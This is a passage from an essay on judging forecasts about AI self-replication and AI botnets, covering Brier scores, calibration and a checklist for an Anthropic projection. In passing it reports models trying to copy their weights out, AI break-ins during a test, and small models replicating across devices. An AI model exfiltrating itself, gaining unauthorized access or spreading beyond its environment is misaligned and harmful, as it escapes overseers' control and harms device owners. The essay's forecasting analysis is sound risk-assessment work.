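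The ratio of these chances, here 4 to 1, is the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts with even odds between the two views multiplies them by 4 if the sign appears, which raises the probability of the fast view from 50 to 80 per cent. If the sign does not appear, the ratio is 40 to 85, and the probability of the fast view falls to 32 per cent. Suppose the fast view implies a 50 per cent chance of a large AI botnet by 2030 and the slow view implies 10 per cent. The overall chance of the botnet would start at 30 per cent, then rise to 42 per cent if the sign appears or fall to 23 per cent if it does not.

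This works only if people set the percentages beforehand, because after a surprising result both sides can usually find a reason why they expected it. Related signs also shouldn't be counted as if they were independent. If the same small model then passes a second test of installing software, that result should count for much less than the first, because a model that passed the first test was likely to pass the second anyway. Using a ratio of 4 again would wrongly push the fast view to 94 per cent.

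Some dramatic results would do little to show which view is right. AISI describes experiments by Anthropic researchers in which models trained to behave in ways that conflicted with their values tried to copy their weights out. AISI infers that the main barrier to replication may be ability, not motivation. If both sides already accept this, another escape attempt would have a likelihood ratio near 1. Progress in the weakest of the four component abilities AISI identifies would be stronger evidence, because a system needs all four to replicate.

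### Scoring the forecaster

When a prediction with a probability comes due, the usual measure is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a long record gets the average of its scores.

Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false, so his score is 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who had said 10 per cent would have scored 0.01. The same review covers Jack Gallagher's prediction that within a year AI developers would "mostly" stop using Adam, a standard method of training models. It rates this as partially correct, and Gallagher also thought the result was mixed. The formula cannot be used to score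 his prediction because he gave no probability and the outcome is neither 1 nor 0.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.30 for claiming that the event is certain and 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. A forecast that says only that something "could" or "might" happen can't be scored, because it gives no probability.

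McLau's missed forecast does not show that he is badly calibrated, because events with a 60 per cent chance do not happen 40 per cent of the time. Greenblatt makes the same point about Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, which he reads as giving it a roughly 50 per cent chance. If the forecast fails, he wants its supporters to admit the error and reconsider, but he thinks one failure should not change anyone's opinion of them much.

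It takes many forecasts to measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten independent forecasts of 60 per cent, four or fewer will come true about one time in six. With a hundred such forecasts, 40 or fewer successes would be almost impossible. Manifold says its prices are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. Even if that is right, the figure is an average across thousands of markets on elections, sport and other subjects, so it gives little assurance about the 82 per cent for self-replicating AI.

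Nobody will make a hundred comparable forecasts of the first AI botnet, so it is more practical to score people on related questions that resolve sooner. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is one such question, and it covers systems outside the AI's designated environment. In July 2025 its 14 forecasters put the median at July 2028, with a 25 per cent chance before the end of January 2027. If the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 count, that 25 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, where lower is better and a coin toss gets 0.25. The break-ins might not count, because they happened during a test with an accidental internet connection, and that test could be considered the designated environment.

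Forecasters can look accurate by changing their forecasts the day before the outcome, so it also matters which version is scored. For some questions, Metaculus scores the forecast that stands at a set "spot scoring time." For the question about ARC and GPT-5, that time was two days after the question opened, more than two years before GPT-5 came out.

Readers can also check whether a person's probabilities are consistent without waiting for the outcome. For example, the chance that AI replicates on the open internet before 2030 cannot exceed the chance that it is able to. The two crowds just mentioned fail a similar check when their forecasts are compared. An AI would almost always need unauthorised access to some devices to spread across many owners' devices, so access should be at least as likely as spread. But Manifold's traders put the chance of spread before 2030 at 82 per cent, while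 Metaculus' forecasters put the chance of access by the same date at less than 75 per cent. Neither group contradicted itself, since they were different people forecasting a few months apart under different rules, but at least one of the two numbers was probably wrong.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a way to reward forecasts that may never resolve. Forecasters try to predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and score better the closer they come. If the groups cannot communicate, their best strategy is usually to forecast the true answer as well as they can and assume the others will too. The weakness is that everyone may share a mistake. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, and a participant who predicted that figure would have got a perfect reciprocal score even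 though AI went on to win gold.

Another check is how much a forecaster's probabilities move. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a good forecaster starts at probability *p* and continues until the outcome is known, the squared changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 50 per cent, that is 0.25. Someone who went from 50 to 90, down to 20, up to 80 and finally to 100 when the event happened would have a total of 1.05. One such path could be bad luck, but a series of them would suggest that the forecaster revises too much.

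### When a warning changes the outcome

Anthropic's October warning is better described as a conditional forecast, though the Indian Express reports that some experts preferred to think of it as a hypothetical. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level in 2026 if those models kept improving at their past pace. Their phrase "they'll match" is firmer than the "could" in some news reports, but it commits them only if the condition holds. If it doesn't, they deserve neither credit nor blame for the forecast.

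Conditions also make forecasts useful for decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who is given a 20 per cent chance of some event still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Comparing two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without, would show whether it would.

Warnings are harder to judge because people may prevent the thing they were warned about. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) gives the timing of the botnet Amodei warned about as six to twelve months, or roughly March to September 2027. If manufacturers and internet providers act on his warning and no botnet appears, the verdict depends on what he meant. If he meant an unconditional probability, it should already have included the chance that people would listen, so the forecast counts as wrong even if the warning did a lot of good. If he meant that the botnet would appear unless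 people acted, the forecast was never tested. He should say which he means before September 2027.

A forecaster can excuse any failed prediction by saying "we prevented it." For the excuse to be credible, the forecaster should have named the precaution in advance, people should have taken it before the deadline, and there should be some sign that it made the difference. For example, many countries have no equivalent of Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords. If AI worms spread mostly where such passwords remain legal, the ban probably helped. If infections are equally rare everywhere, something else explains the absence of a botnet, perhaps that the AI was never good enough.

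Sometimes one can estimate whether a precaution was strong enough. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that isolating infected networks cleared 92 per cent of Mirai infections in 14 days, or about 16.5 per cent of the remaining infections each day. In the simple growth model described earlier, even the slowest AI replicator keeps growing unless defenders remove 20 per cent a day. Providers that only matched their performance against Mirai could not claim on that basis alone to have stopped such a system, though fixing the flaw on each device would also leave it fewer devices to spread to.

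Anthropic would have trouble using this excuse, because its researchers apparently do not expect hardening to prevent replication altogether. Cybernews quotes them as recommending that people harden their systems but also prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

The end-2026 projection is also much less exposed to the problem than the botnet warning, because it concerns what a model can do in a closed test, which better passwords on real televisions would not affect. Developers could prevent the projected result only by holding back capable small models or training them differently. Publication could also make the result more likely. By announcing which test small models nearly pass, Anthropic has given other laboratories a reason to try it, and perhaps a target to train for.

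### Anthropic's projection on 31 December

These methods can be combined into a checklist for the forecast that comes due first.

1. **Whose wording?** Anthropic's own, not the stronger version in The Straits Times. Cybernews describes a model small enough for low-cost devices, but at one byte per parameter a 30-billion-parameter model needs more than seven times the memory of one of the test's television boxes.
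2. **Which models?** Those with up to 30 billion parameters in total, released by 31 December. Outsiders cannot check unreleased ones.
3. **What must they do?** Match GLM-5.2 on the same eight-device network, with the break-in step left out and no help from a larger model. They do not have to spread copies of their own weights, which Anthropic expected only "soon after".
4. **How often?** Anthropic did not say. GLM-5.2 reached every device in four trials of five, but a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would fall short of four in five about a quarter of the time. Twelve successes in 20 trials would be a better standard. A model as good as that would pass 99 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in only 40 per cent of trials would pass about 6 per cent of the time.
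5. **Did the condition hold?** Compare small models' scores on the Epoch index in late 2026 with their earlier trend.
6. **Who decides?** Preferably a tester with no stake in the answer, using Anthropic's network or a faithful copy.
7. **With what probability?** None, so there is no Brier score. If "they'll match" means 90 per cent, a miss would score a painful 0.81.

The table gives the verdict in the most likely situations.

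| Situation on 31 December | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A small model has passed the test at GLM-5.2's rate | Hit |
| Testers have tried the best small models, none passed, and small models kept improving at their past rate | Miss |
| None passed, but small models improved more slowly than before | Condition failed, forecast not tested |
| A small model succeeds in one trial out of 20 | Undecidable on Anthropic's wording, short of the mark under the 12-in-20 standard |
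| A small model has copied itself once, onto one prepared machine | Irrelevant, since this had already happened |
| Nobody has published a suitable test | Undecidable for now |

In the last case, testers could still settle the question in 2027. Anyone who keeps the weights of an open model released by 31 December 2026 can test the same model months later. They would also have to use a scaffold from 2026, because a better one could give the model an ability it did not have by the deadline.
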